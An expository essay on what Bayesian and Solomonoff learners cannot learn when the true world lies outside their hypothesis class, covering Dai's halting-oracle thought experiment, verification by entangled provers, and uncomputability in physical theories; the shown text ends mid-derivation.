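# What a Bayesian learner cannot learn when its hypotheses leave out the true world

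## Priors, hypothesis classes and the worlds they leave out

In Bayesian inference, a learner starts with a set of possible explanations, gives each one a probability, and revises those probabilities as observations arrive. Statisticians fit models this way, many philosophers treat the method as a standard of rational belief, and computer scientists have built an idealised theory of prediction on it.

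Someone has to choose a Bayesian learner's hypotheses before the data arrive, and Bayesian updating does not add any later. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011), a long defence of that idealised theory, counts this among the Bayesian framework's problems, because the framework has a rule for updating beliefs but none for deciding how much belief to give a hypothesis that someone invents afterwards. A learner's hypothesis class is the set of possible worlds, or ways of predicting, to which it gives any probability, and this set may not include the true process.

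### Bayes' rule and the prior of zero

Write x for the data so far and H for a hypothesis. The prior, P(H), is the learner's probability for H before seeing x. The likelihood, P(x | H), is the probability that H gives to the data. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the learner's probability for H afterwards:

P(H | x) = P(x | H) · P(H) / P(x)

Here P(x) is the sum of likelihood times prior over every hypothesis in the class. If P(H) = 0, the numerator is zero for any x, and so is the posterior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the update into two steps, neither of which can raise a probability from zero. The first step sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence contradicts to zero. The second multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they again sum to one.

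A very small prior behaves differently from a prior of zero. Suppose a learner gives a one-in-a-million probability to a coin having heads on both sides, and the rest to its being fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the two-headed coin. After 20 heads in a row the two hypotheses are about equally probable, and after 30 the two-headed coin has about 99.9 percent of the probability. If its prior had been exactly zero, its probability would have stayed at zero however many heads came up.

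Some philosophers conclude that no coherent hypothesis should get probability zero, a requirement known as regularity. *Humility and Complexity* (Greco, 2025) quotes David Lewis's argument that a learner with zeros in the prior would "stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions" whatever the evidence. The usual objection comes from infinite hypothesis classes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, an agent spreads belief evenly over every possible bias of a coin from 0 to 1. The probability that the bias lies between a and b is then b − a, so the hypothesis that the coin is exactly fair gets 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, yet the agent does not seem incoherent. Lewis replied by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number.

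A zero prior of this sort does little harm to prediction, because biases very near 0.5 together have positive probability and give nearly the same forecasts as 0.5 itself. Rathmanner and Hutter report that, for reasonably smooth continuous classes, the bound on total prediction error increases only by a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of observations. A zero prior matters when the hypothesis has no such close neighbours in the class.

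Greco objects to regularity on computational grounds. Giving every coherent hypothesis some probability creates an enormous space of possibilities, and exact Bayesian inference is already NP-hard, so no known algorithm for it stays fast as problems grow. Infinitesimals do not remove this difficulty. On Greco's account, a limited agent first picks a "small world" to think about, then applies probabilities inside it. If Greco is right, every actual reasoner works with a hypothesis class that leaves out some possibilities.

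### Hypotheses about the world and rules for predicting

A complete hypothesis, such as "each toss independently lands heads with probability 0.7," gives a probability to every finite string of observations. The claim that the coin lands heads between 50 and 75 percent of the time is incomplete because it covers many distributions and so leaves the probability of heads-heads-tails undetermined.

Anything that assigns probabilities to strings also gives forecasts, because the probability of the next symbol is the probability of the longer string divided by that of the shorter one. It can therefore be read either as a hypothesis about the world or as a rule for predicting. Read as a hypothesis, the 0.7 coin is a claim about how the tosses come about. Read as a rule, it forecasts 70 percent every time, which may score well even on a sequence produced by a deterministic device. Sterkenburg (2026),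 in *Solomonoff Induction*, attaches a different standard of success to each reading. A learner with a class of hypotheses is reliable if its forecasts converge to the true probabilities whenever the truth is in the class. A learner with a pool of predictors is optimal if it does about as well as any of them on whatever sequence occurs, a standard that does not refer to a true process.

Two learners can make identical forecasts while holding different beliefs about the hypotheses. Suppose there are three hypotheses about a string of bits: every bit is 0, every bit is 1, or a single fair coin toss at the start decided which of those two it would be. One learner gives each hypothesis a probability of one third. Another gives one half to each of the first two and zero to the third. Their forecasts agree on every string because the third hypothesis is an equal mixture of the first two. Leon Lang's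 *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* uses an example of this form to distinguish a prior over hypotheses from the predictions it induces.

### Mixtures, log loss and Kullback–Leibler divergence

A Bayesian learner forecasts with the weighted average of its hypotheses, or mixture. If w(ν) is the prior weight of hypothesis ν, the mixture ξ gives a string x the probability

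ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x)

A Bayesian learner has two hypotheses about a stream of bits. The probability that each bit is 1 is 0.4 under the first and 0.6 under the second. Each hypothesis has a prior probability of one half, and the stream begins 1, 1, 0, 1.

| Bits seen | Belief in 0.4 | Belief in 0.6 | Forecast that the next bit is 1 | Next bit | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 | 1.000 |
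| 1 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.520 | 1 | 0.943 |
| 1 1 | 0.308 | 0.692 | 0.538 | 0 | 1.115 |
| 1 1 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.520 | 1 | 0.943 |
| 1 1 0 1 | 0.308 | 0.692 | 0.538 | | |

Log loss, in the last column, is the penalty for a forecast. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, measured in bits. The loss is one bit for a forecast of one half, whatever the outcome, zero for full confidence in the right outcome, and infinite when something happens that was given probability zero. The probability of a whole string is the product of the step-by-step forecasts, so the total loss over the string is minus the logarithm of that probability. On 1101 the mixture loses 4.00 bits, the 0.6 rule 3.53 and the 0.4 rule 4.70.

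The mixture's regret against the 0.6 rule, meaning its extra total loss, is thus 0.47 bits. Every term in the sum that defines ξ is positive or zero, so ξ(x) is at least w(ν) · ν(x) for each ν in the class. This property is called dominance. It implies that the regret against a rule with weight one half is at most one bit, however long the stream runs.

Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average extra log loss from forecasting with one distribution, q, when another, p, is true:

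D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) )

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes a. If the true chance of a 1 is 0.6, a forecast of 0.5 costs an extra 0.029 bits per observation on average, and a forecast of 0.4 costs 0.117. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and the order of the two matters. Forecasting a fair coin when the outcome is certain to be heads costs one bit, while forecasting certain heads from a fair coin costs infinitely much.

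### Programs and the halting problem

The most ambitious proposal for how large a hypothesis class can be includes everything a computer program can produce. It is based on the Turing machine, an imaginary device with an endless tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. Every serious attempt to define a mechanical procedure has turned out to be equivalent to this machine. Something is computable if a Turing machine can produce it, or equivalently, if a program on an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory can.

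Programs are finite texts, so a numbered list can include them all. There are too many infinite sequences of bits for any such list, so most sequences have no program that generates them, although every sequence that a step-by-step recipe can produce does have one. In *On Computable Numbers*, Alan Turing (1936) noted that the computable numbers are enumerable in this way. He also used his model of a computing machine to show that no mechanical method can solve the Entscheidungsproblem, David Hilbert's problem of deciding which formulas of logic are provable.

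The best-known uncomputable problem is telling whether a given program ever stops. Suppose a program, Halt, could always predict this correctly. Then one could write another program, Contrary, that takes a program's text and uses Halt to predict whether that program would stop when run on its own text. Contrary loops forever if Halt predicts that the program would stop, and stops otherwise. When run on its own text, Contrary therefore does the opposite of what Halt predicts, so Halt cannot exist. A device that did predict every case correctly would be a halting oracle.

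A computer can still approach the correct values from below by writing a 0 for every program in the list, running them all in parallel, and changing a program's 0 to a 1 when it stops. Each entry eventually reaches its correct value and stays there, but nobody can tell in general whether a remaining 0 is final. A quantity is semicomputable if a program can approach it from below this way, even if the program never indicates how close it is.

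### Building the Solomonoff mixture

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture meant to cover every pattern that a program could generate. One of his versions averages over all computable probability distributions on bit sequences. There are only countably many, so each can have a positive weight. But no program can list all of these distributions and nothing else, because it would have to separate the programs that always produce an answer from those that get stuck. Leonid Levin's rigorous construction, from the early 1970s, avoids this problem by including the programs that get stuck.

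The construction starts from a monotone machine, which reads input bits one at a time and writes output bits that it can never erase. If the input bits come from fair coin tosses, the output is also random, and the machine defines a probability ν(x) that the output begins with the string x. An input of length ℓ has probability 2^(−ℓ) of being tossed, and ν(x) is the sum of these probabilities over all inputs that are just long enough to make the machine write x.

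Some machines stop producing output without halting. For example, a machine might read one fair random bit, then print 1s forever if the bit is 0, or print a single 1 and compute forever without further output if the bit is 1. It gives the string 1 probability one, the string 11 probability one half, and the string 10 probability zero. The missing half is the probability that nothing follows the first 1. An ordinary probability distribution satisfies ν(x0) + ν(x1) = ν(x), while a semimeasure allows the sum to be smaller. Screening out the machines that lose probability in this way would require solving the halting problem, since one can build a machine that prints its next bit only after some chosen program halts.

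The probabilities are semicomputable for a related reason. A program can run the machine on all inputs in parallel and add each input's contribution once x appears in the output. The running total only rises, but however long the program has run, a slow input may still add more.

Because one can list the monotone machines, one can also mix them. The Solomonoff mixture is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x)

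where the sum runs over all semicomputable semimeasures ν, and K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies ν. A hypothesis that takes ten more bits to describe gets about a thousandth of the weight. The coding scheme, in which no program is the beginning of another, keeps the sum of the weights from exceeding one. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) gives a looser definition that admits any positive, semicomputable weights with a sum of at most one. There is also a description without explicit weights: run a universal machine, one that can imitate all the others, on coin tosses, and M(x) is, up to a constant factor, the chance that its output begins with x.

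The mixture is itself a semicomputable semimeasure, so it belongs to the class it dominates, which is uncommon. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* compares seven classes of measures and semimeasures to determine, for each pair, whether one class contains a member that dominates every member of the other. The 49 comparisons reduce to four basic cases, and in two of them no dominating member exists.

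Sterkenburg has two reservations about the result. First, the probabilities M gives to strings are semicomputable, but a forecast is a ratio of two of them and may not be, because approximations to a ratio can go up as well as down. Second, the mixture is not unique, because its weights depend on the choice of universal machine. For a given string, the ratio between the probabilities from two such choices can be arbitrarily large. Rathmanner and Hutter answer that the extreme cases need a machine with the string practically built in, though they concede that nobody has rigorously defined a "natural" machine.

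### What the learner can count on when the truth is in the class

A learning problem is realizable if the true process is in the hypothesis class. For such problems Bayesian prediction comes with a strong guarantee. Let μ be the true process, an ordinary distribution that loses no probability, and let w(μ) > 0 be its prior weight. At each step, take the squared difference between the mixture's forecast and the true probability. Then the expected total of these squared errors, over the whole infinite future, is at most

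ln( 1 / w(μ) )

For the two-hypothesis example, this bound is ln 2, or about 0.69. For the Solomonoff mixture it is K(μ) · ln 2, so the total error is at most about 69 for a process with a 100-bit description. Because the total over infinitely many steps is finite, the errors must tend to zero, and the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one.

The proof first bounds the squared error at each step by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the mixture's forecast from the true one. The expected divergences at each step add up to the divergence between the two distributions over whole strings. That divergence is the average of a logarithm, the log of each string's true probability divided by its probability under the mixture. By dominance, the mixture gives each string at least w(μ) times its true probability, so the logarithm is never more than ln(1/w(μ)), and neither is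 its average.

The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. A simple sequence may turn complicated after a million bits, and K(μ) already includes the information needed to describe that change. The forecasts converge, but the learner may never identify μ. This matters little to someone who only wants predictions, but a good deal to someone who wants an explanation. "With probability one" means with probability one according to μ. Sterkenburg notes that for any two Solomonoff mixtures, there are individual sequences on which their forecasts never converge to each other.

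### Three ways to be outside

The guarantee requires w(μ) to be positive, so the hypothesis class must contain the true environment. Rathmanner and Hutter call this the only restriction on the class. A model or prior is misspecified if its class leaves out the true environment.

A world can fall outside the hypothesis class by being uncomputable. For example, the sequence that records which programs halt is well defined, but no program can print it. Rathmanner and Hutter observe that adding all the uncomputable environments to Solomonoff's class would change nothing, because a world with no finite program gets a universal prior of exactly zero. They do not think this is a serious limitation, since every physical system known to them is computable, given a source of random bits where quantum mechanics requires one. Sterkenburg replies that calling the class universal on these grounds assumes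 that nature computes, a thesis that is hard to evaluate. Sterkenburg also cites the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that, so far as Schervish knows, nature is not under the computability restrictions that bind statisticians.

A world may also lack fixed probabilities. Suppose a coin's chance of heads stays between 50 and 75 percent but varies within that range without following any law, statistical or otherwise. The range describes the coin correctly, but no single distribution over strings does, so there is no true distribution μ for the class to contain.

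Most often, the true world that a hypothesis class leaves out is a simple one. A learner who allows only biases of 0.4 and 0.6 leaves out a coin of bias 0.9, which a few lines of code could simulate. An analyst who fits straight lines to a curve makes the same kind of omission. Widening the class has a drawback, though. The weights must sum to one, so each added hypothesis reduces the weight left for the others, which raises ln(1/w(μ)). Rathmanner and Hutter therefore recommend the smallest class that still contains the truth. To follow that advice, a learner must already know enough about the truth to be sure that the class contains it.

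## A black box said to solve the halting problem

The record of which programs halt is one of the uncomputable sequences that Solomonoff's class leaves out. In 1958 the logician Martin Davis asked how anyone could rule out being handed a device that computes such a sequence, "perhaps by some extraterrestrial visitors". Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007) quote his question at the start of *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, which studies how one might test such a device. By then the computer engineer Wei Dai had used a similar scene to object to Solomonoff's prior.

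### The aliens' free sample

Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagines that an advanced alien civilisation contacts Earth and reports that some laws of physics are uncomputable. The aliens claim to make black boxes that solve the halting problem, answering one query per hour. They give away one sample and offer more at a reasonable price, on condition that nobody opens them. Scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find nothing that conflicts with the claim.

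Many people are now ready to buy, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids it. Its designers gave it a Solomonoff-style universal distribution as its prior. The AI therefore assigns halting oracles a probability of zero and concludes that the sample has answered every query correctly by chance.

Dai argues that people, unlike the learner, would start out sceptical but eventually be persuaded by enough correct answers. If so, the prior fails to capture what people mean by induction. Dai leaves open whether the fault lies in this formalism, in any formalism, or in the intuition itself.

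In the story, the AI gives oracles a zero prior and concludes that the box's correct answers are luck. The zero prior follows from how Solomonoff built the hypothesis class, but the conclusion about luck, which is a claim about prediction, does not.

### Why a stronger prior has the same gap

One can enlarge the hypothesis class to include the aliens' box by connecting a Turing machine to a halting oracle and building the mixture from programs for this stronger machine. A simple program can then match the box by passing each query to the oracle and copying the reply. But the stronger machines have their own halting problem, and by the argument with the program Contrary, none of their programs can solve it.

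Dai observes that a prior based on any type of computer gives zero probability to a device that solves that computer's halting problem. Mixing the priors from every finite level of the hierarchy of such devices does not help either, because a device that solves the halting problem for all those levels is more powerful than any of them.

Dai had earlier proposed skipping the hierarchy by measuring complexity in the language of a formal set theory. Each description of length l, in an alphabet of n symbols, would add n^(−l) to the weight of the object it describes, even if no program can produce that object. A halting oracle has a short description of this kind, so it would get a positive prior.

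No one can calculate some of these weights. A commenter on a later post by Dai, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, asked about the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". The continuum hypothesis concerns the sizes of infinite sets, and the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. Dai replied that the weight should go to whichever number is correct, and that the difficulty of using such a prior resembles that of using Solomonoff's.

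The set-theoretic prior also leaves out some universes. Dai's example is a universe containing a device that decides the truth of any statement of set theory. Such a universe has no finite description in the language of set theory, so the prior gives it zero weight, although Dai considers it very unlikely rather than impossible.

### The arguments from Tarski and Berry

This example works because, as the logician Alfred Tarski proved, a sufficiently strong formal language cannot define truth for its own statements. If it could, one could write a sentence in it that was true exactly when it was not true. In *Open Problems*, Dai applies the theorem to any prior based on a second-order logic, which can generalise over properties as well as objects. If an alien claimed to have a device that recognised every truth of that logic, the prior would give the claim zero probability.

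One commenter objected that zero might be the right probability, because such a device could not exist. If it answered any question about its own universe, someone could ask whether it will answer "No" to that same question, and neither "Yes" nor "No" would be correct. Dai replied that the device need only report the truths of the logic, a narrower subject than the universe containing the device. Describing that universe would require a richer language.

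The commenter also said that Tarski's theorem affects every formal language, so it seems odd to hold it against one prior. Dai agreed that the problem is general, and wanted either a method of induction that gives a non-zero prior to a truth-telling device for any formal language, or a principled reason why some of these devices deserve a prior of zero. Tarski's theorem rules out the first option for a prior whose hypotheses are all descriptions in one fixed language.

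Dai's other argument adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases such as "the smallest number not definable in under twenty words". That phrase is itself a definition in under twenty words. In *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Dai (2009) takes any probability distribution P and considers the first object x, in dictionary order, for which P(x) is less than 1/3^^^3. (The number 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing more than seven trillion 3s.) This description of x is short, so a prior that favours everything with a short description should give x far more probability than P does. Therefore, no distribution P is such a prior.

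Critics of this argument questioned whether the description is short. It mentions P, so a full description of x must include a description of P, which could be long. If P is Solomonoff's mixture, the description also gives no way to compute x, and Solomonoff's prior gives weight only to descriptions that do. Dai answered that uncomputable physics might let someone build a device that finds x and shows it to us.

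In the 2009 discussion, the AI researcher Abram Demski doubted that description length should be the only thing that determines probability, and asked whether the argument could rely on dominance alone. Dai produced a version that does. Define a second distribution, P′, as follows:

P′(x) = 1/3^n if x is the first object with P(x) < 1/3^^^n

P′(x) = c · P(x) otherwise

The constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. As n grows, the ratio of P′ to P on these special objects increases without limit, so P does not dominate P′. Defining P′ requires a language at most one level above that of P in Tarski's hierarchy, where each language can define truth for the one below. This result is consistent with the Solomonoff mixture's dominance over its own class, because the P′ built from that mixture falls outside the class.

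Demski suggested that a good prior might still be vulnerable to Dai's argument but come with an explanation of why this is acceptable. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher, offered the explanation that the mixture already contains every computable way of predicting.

### What finite tests can show

Suppose the scientists have recorded n correct answers from the box. Some program gives the same answers, if only by storing them in a table. A more compact imitator stores one number, a time limit long enough for every halting program up to some size to finish. It runs each program until the limit and answers "never halts" if the program is still running. No finite record can rule out all such imitators.

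The two possible answers also differ in how well anyone can check them. Running the program will eventually confirm a correct answer of "halts", though that could take longer than anyone can wait, but it can only refute an answer of "never halts". Confirming that a program never halts requires a proof, and Leitsch and colleagues point out that no proof system covers every case. If one did, a computer could solve the halting problem by running the program while searching for a proof that it never stops, since one of the two would always succeed.

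Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the 2005 discussion, doubted that the scientists' tests would show much. A box that gets solved problems right might only have more computing power than humanity. Unsolved problems whose answers are easy to check belong to the class NP, and Finney notes that the aliens might have a fast algorithm for everything in that class (*Re: is induction unformalizable?*, 2005). Such an algorithm would be surprising, but much less so than a true oracle.

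Dai (2005), in a reply under the same title, proposed testing the box on hard random problems built around solutions chosen in advance. This would catch a box that only repeats known results. The test does not fully answer Finney, because a fast algorithm for NP problems would also find those solutions.

Leitsch and colleagues consider a similar test using halting questions that people have already settled by proof. One wrong answer would show that the box is faulty. If every answer were right, and the response time did not depend on how complex the known proofs were, the box would at least behave unlike a proof-searching program. They do not call this verification, because the test covers only finitely many of the infinitely many queries in the claim.

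Logicians had argued over a limited version of the box in 2004, on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. In Harvey Friedman's scenario, the aliens' device handles only small Turing machines. Davis (2004), in *Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"*, imagined giving it a machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, meaning that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. Davis asked whether anyone would accept the answer "doesn't halt" as a proof of the conjecture, and added that the situation would be different if the aliens explained how the device worked.

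Taranovsky's *On Hypercomputation* argued that people could verify a device with a size limit, but that verifying a full oracle would require checking that it still worked when the input was larger than the number of atoms in the universe. *Re: On Hypercomputation* replied that the main difficulty was the device's inner workings, not size, because every proposal so far seems to need infinite precision or an infinite extrapolation of physical theory. It added that even a small machine can raise a question about measurable cardinals, a kind of infinite set far beyond ordinary mathematics, and that there was no apparent way to verify the device's answer.

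The philosopher Toby Ord argued the opposite in *Re: The Myth of Hypercomputation*. He asked whether a sceptic would still reject a machine's answers if people had used and checked them for 1,000 years without finding an error, and if long-settled physics explained how the machine worked. Ord and Davis disagree less than they seem to, since both would give great weight to an explanation of the mechanism. Dai's aliens keep their boxes sealed, so the scientists have only the record of answers.

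Finite tests cannot prove that a machine adds correctly either, because it might fail on numbers above some limit. But a Solomonoff learner can still come to favour true addition, because addition has a short program, and a program that imitates it only up to a particular large number usually has to be longer. The learner cannot come to favour a true halting oracle in this way, because its hypotheses include only imitations of one.

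### Checking halting claims with entangled provers

A checker can sometimes verify a claim by questioning whoever makes it, even when the claim has no short written proof. Suppose a prover with unlimited computing power claims that two networks differ in structure, not just in the labels on their points. The checker secretly picks one of them, shuffles its labels and asks which network it came from. The prover can always tell if the structures differ, but can only guess if they are the same, in which case the chance of answering correctly in all N rounds is 1 in 2^N.

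*Favorite Theorems* (2024), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, explains how far this idea extends. By asking random questions, a fast checker can verify one prover's answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Two provers who cannot communicate can prove much more, because the checker can compare their answers. If they also share quantum entanglement, which correlates their measurements without letting them send messages, they can convince the checker that a program halts.

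Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) proved this last result in *MIP\* = RE*. RE is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can confirm in finite time, and the halting problem is the standard example. Their method quickly converts the text of any program into a game for two entangled players. If the program halts, the players' best possible chance of winning is 1, and otherwise it is at most one half. The checker's work depends on the program's length, not its running time, so the checker can confirm that a program halts even when observing the halt would take longer than the age of the universe.

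The theorem would only partly help Dai's scientists. They would need two boxes that shared entanglement and could not communicate. As Lin (2025) explains in *MIPco = coRE*, the entanglement needed in the original proof also grows with the program's running time. The main limit is that the method can confirm that a program halts, but not that it runs forever. If two boxes lose the game, the program may never halt, or the boxes may just have played badly.

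Lin's theorem reverses this under a different model of entanglement. In the model used by Ji and colleagues, each player measures a separate part of a shared system. In the more general commuting-operator model, both players measure a single system, and the only requirement is that the order of their measurements makes no difference. Under that model, the claims that a fast checker can confirm are the "never halts" claims. An experiment could in principle distinguish the two models, but the known game for doing so has question and answer sets of around 10^20 elements. Under either model, each game concerns one program, so winning any finite number of games would leave infinitely many queries untested.

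### How much information the answers contain

Dai's AI attributed the correct answers to luck. Whether a Solomonoff learner would do the same depends on how the probability its mixture assigns to those answers compares with the probability of getting them by tossing a coin.

If we know that exactly k of the first n programs in some standard list halt, we can work out which ones do. We run all n programs in parallel until k of them have stopped, which must happen eventually. The programs still running will never stop. For example, if five of the first eight programs halt, the three still running after the fifth one stops will run forever.

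Since k lies between 0 and n, writing it down takes about log n bits, with logarithms to base 2. This result is usually called Barzdins's lemma, after a 1968 paper by Janis Barzdins. Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi (2008), in *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences*, state it for any set whose members a program can list: given n, the first n yes-or-no answers about membership compress to log n + c bits, where c does not depend on n. Including n itself takes about log n more bits. Kummer showed, in *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets*, that some such sets need about 2 log n bits.

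The Solomonoff mixture puts no limit on computing time, so it includes the counting recipe for every n and k. By dominance, the mixture's total log loss on the first n answers is at most the length of the right recipe, which is about 2 log n bits plus a small overhead.

In the story, the box answers one query per hour, or about 877,000 in a century. Since n and k each fit into 20 bits, the mixture loses about 40 bits plus the overhead over that century, while coin tossing loses 877,000 bits. The mixture loses more than one bit whenever it gives the correct answer a probability below one half, so even with 1,000 bits of overhead, this can happen at most about 1,040 times. An ideal Solomonoff learner would therefore reject the hypothesis of pure chance quite early and conclude that the box follows some program. It would revise its view of which program as the answers accumulated.

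A forecaster that is itself a program may do much worse. The counting recipe must wait for the slowest of the k programs to stop, and no computable function of n bounds that wait. The second half of Barzdins's lemma, as Daylight and colleagues state it, concerns descriptions that a computer can unpack within a computable time limit. For some listable set, whatever the limit, the shortest such description of the first n answers is at least a fixed fraction of n bits long.

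To find out whether a number is in this set, we can ask the box whether a program that searches the listing for that number ever halts. If a computable forecaster had a small total log loss on the answers, it would give a short description of them that a computer could unpack within a computable time limit. The lemma rules out such a description, so every computable forecaster's loss on these queries grows in proportion to n, while the ideal mixture's loss grows only like log n.

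### Why the order of the queries matters

The counting argument assumes that a short program can generate the list of queries, for instance by listing all programs from shortest to longest. The argument also works without this assumption for a version of the mixture that receives each query as an input. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of at most L bits, so the number of them that halt fits into L + 1 bits. That number determines the answer to every query of up to L bits, in any order, even if the scientists choose each query based on earlier answers. This version of the mixture therefore loses about L bits in total, plus overhead.

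This guarantee is strong for a million short queries but useless for 100 queries of 1,000 bits each. Someone who chooses the queries well can make every answer a surprise. Let Ω be the probability that a universal machine halts when its program comes from coin tosses. The questioner first asks the box whether Ω is greater than 1/2. This is a halting question, because a program can add up the probabilities of the inputs on which the machine halts, as it finds them, and stop when the total passes 1/2. If the answer is yes, the questioner asks about 3/4, and otherwise about 1/4, and continues to halve the range.

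The answers are the binary digits of Ω. Péter Gács's *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) compare the halting list with Ω, which stores the same information as densely as possible. The first n entries of the list hold at most about log n bits of it. No program can compress the first n digits of Ω by more than a fixed amount, so even the ideal mixture predicts them hardly better than a coin toss. This does not contradict the general bound, because the nth question itself contains about n digits.

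### Relying on the box without believing in it

Using the box's answers is easier than predicting them. A commenter on *Open Problems* describes how to predict what a program will do, given the box's answer. If the answer is "never halts", the predictor forecasts that the program will not stop at any step. If the answer is "halts", the predictor assigns a small probability to stopping at every step. It then mixes these forecasts with a fallback, in case the box is wrong.

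The strategy takes the box's answers as inputs, so it needs no oracle of its own and is computable. The mixture includes it with a fixed weight, and it works for any order of queries, including the questions about Ω. An ordinary program could also learn this strategy. As the scientists' checks kept agreeing with the box, Dai's AI would come to rely on the box when predicting what programs do, and would have no reason to attribute the agreement to chance.

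The learner would still not believe that the box is a halting oracle. Another commenter argues that a Solomonoff learner assigns no probability to that statement, since it assigns probabilities only to observations, and every finite series of observations gets a positive probability. The closest statement about observations is that the box will correctly answer every query in an endless list. For the standard list of programs, this has probability zero, because any infinite sequence whose probability under the mixture stays above some fixed positive number must be computable, and the sequence of correct answers is not. The learner can therefore be almost sure that the next answer will be correct while being certain that the box will eventually make a mistake.

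In another reply to Dai's message, Goertzel (2005) denied that this difference means anything to a finite mind. He argued that no evidence such a mind could understand would distinguish "uncomputable" from "uncomputable with the resources I have", so a correct account of induction should give the two the same probability. Demski, by contrast, wanted a prior that could explicitly recognise a halting oracle, given enough evidence.

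Goertzel is right that no finite record can distinguish the oracle from every imitator. But each imitator with a fixed limit eventually fails, and its replacement needs a larger limit built in, while the description "answers every halting question correctly" stays the same length. If a learner gave the oracle a positive prior, the oracle's probability would approach one as correct answers accumulated.

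The approach would be slow, because the imitators in the mixture also predict most of the answers. Over the century of hourly queries, in the standard order, the odds in favour of the oracle would grow by a factor of at most about 2^40, times a constant for the overhead. If chance were the only rival, the factor would be 2^877,000. The learner would also need to know the right answers already to calculate these odds, since the oracle hypothesis gives probability one to the correct record and zero to any other.

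## Physical theories with uncomputable outcomes

Dai's aliens claimed that some laws of physics are uncomputable. No physicist has established such a law, but several respected theories lead to quantities that no program can compute. Rathmanner and Hutter defend Solomonoff's class on the grounds that every physical system known to them is computable given random bits. Whether that defence holds depends on what the uncomputable quantities imply for observations.

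A physical theory falls outside that class only if no program can approximate, to any desired accuracy, the probabilities that the theory gives to observations. A theory can raise undecidable questions about the long run and still belong to the class. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, a short program can compute the state at any step, but no program can decide for every starting pattern whether it eventually dies out. Myrvold, in *Computability in Quantum Mechanics*, calls this kind of uncomputability routine, because it arises in any theory that lets someone build a computer, even one made of colliding billiard balls. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues drew conclusions about a theory of everything from undecidability in physics. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025), a comment on their work, makes a similar point to Myrvold's, that undecidable statements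 about nature do not show that uncomputable steps occur in nature.

### The physical Church–Turing thesis

The original Church–Turing thesis concerns what a person can calculate by following fixed rules. In *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Copeland and Shagrir distinguish modest, bold and super-bold versions of a thesis about physics that often goes by the same name. As *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) defines them, the modest version is that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical computing system computes. The bold version is that a Turing machine can simulate every physical system, and the super-bold version is that every physical aspect of every real system is computable. A Game of Life on an endless grid would violate only the super-bold version. Solomonoff's class includes the true world only if something close to the bold version is true, with random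 bits allowed.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini defends the modest version in *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, provided that a process counts only if a finite observer can use it to obtain a function's values. David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each proposed a form of the bold version in 1985. *Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses* (2008) mentions a suggestion to make the thesis an axiom of physics, much as repeated failures to build a perpetual-motion machine led to the second law of thermodynamics. In *Physical Uncomputability*, Copeland (2017) considers it an open question whether the physical world is computable and argues that the original thesis does not settle it.

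*Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) points out that the answer can also differ from one physical theory to another. In *Physical hypercomputation and the Church-Turing thesis*, Shagrir and Pitowsky describe a device, compatible with general relativity, that computes a function no Turing machine can. A computer runs a program along one path through a suitably curved spacetime, forever if necessary, and sends a signal if the program halts. An observer on another path can receive any such signal within a finite time, so if none has come by then, the program never halts. The computer needs endless time and memory, and Piccinini argues that nobody has shown that a finite observer could use such a device.

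*Goedel and Physics* describes another candidate, an example from Robert Geroch and James Hartle in which a theory of quantum gravity predicts a quantity by adding up terms that no program can list. This would be a more direct problem for Solomonoff's class, because the uncomputability might affect a predicted number. But a sum can be computable even if the obvious way of calculating it is not, and physicists have not settled on a theory of quantum gravity.

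### A wave with an uncomputable height

A real number is computable if a program can approximate it to within any error the user chooses. *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability* (Boche and Pohl, 2022) gives the example of a discharging capacitor. At almost any time, its voltage is computable, even though, like most real numbers, it has endless digits that never repeat and that no computer can print in full.

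In *The wave equation with computable initial data* (1981), Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that a wave in three dimensions can start in a computable state and reach an uncomputable one. Boche and Pohl work through a version with a spherical wave. At time 0 the wave is at rest and fills a shell around a central point, with height q(r) at distance r. It travels at speed 1, so the part at distance t reaches the centre at time t, from all directions at once. The height at the centre is then

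u(t) = q(t) + t · q′(t)

where q′ is the slope of q. At time 2π, this height is computable only if the slope q′(2π) is. The problem is now to find a computable function with an uncomputable slope.

One can build such a function from ripples. Run every program in a numbered list in parallel, and add a ripple each time one halts. If the nth program to halt is number a(n) in the list, its ripple is

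2^(−a(n)) · 2^(−n) · sin( 2^n · (r − 2π) )

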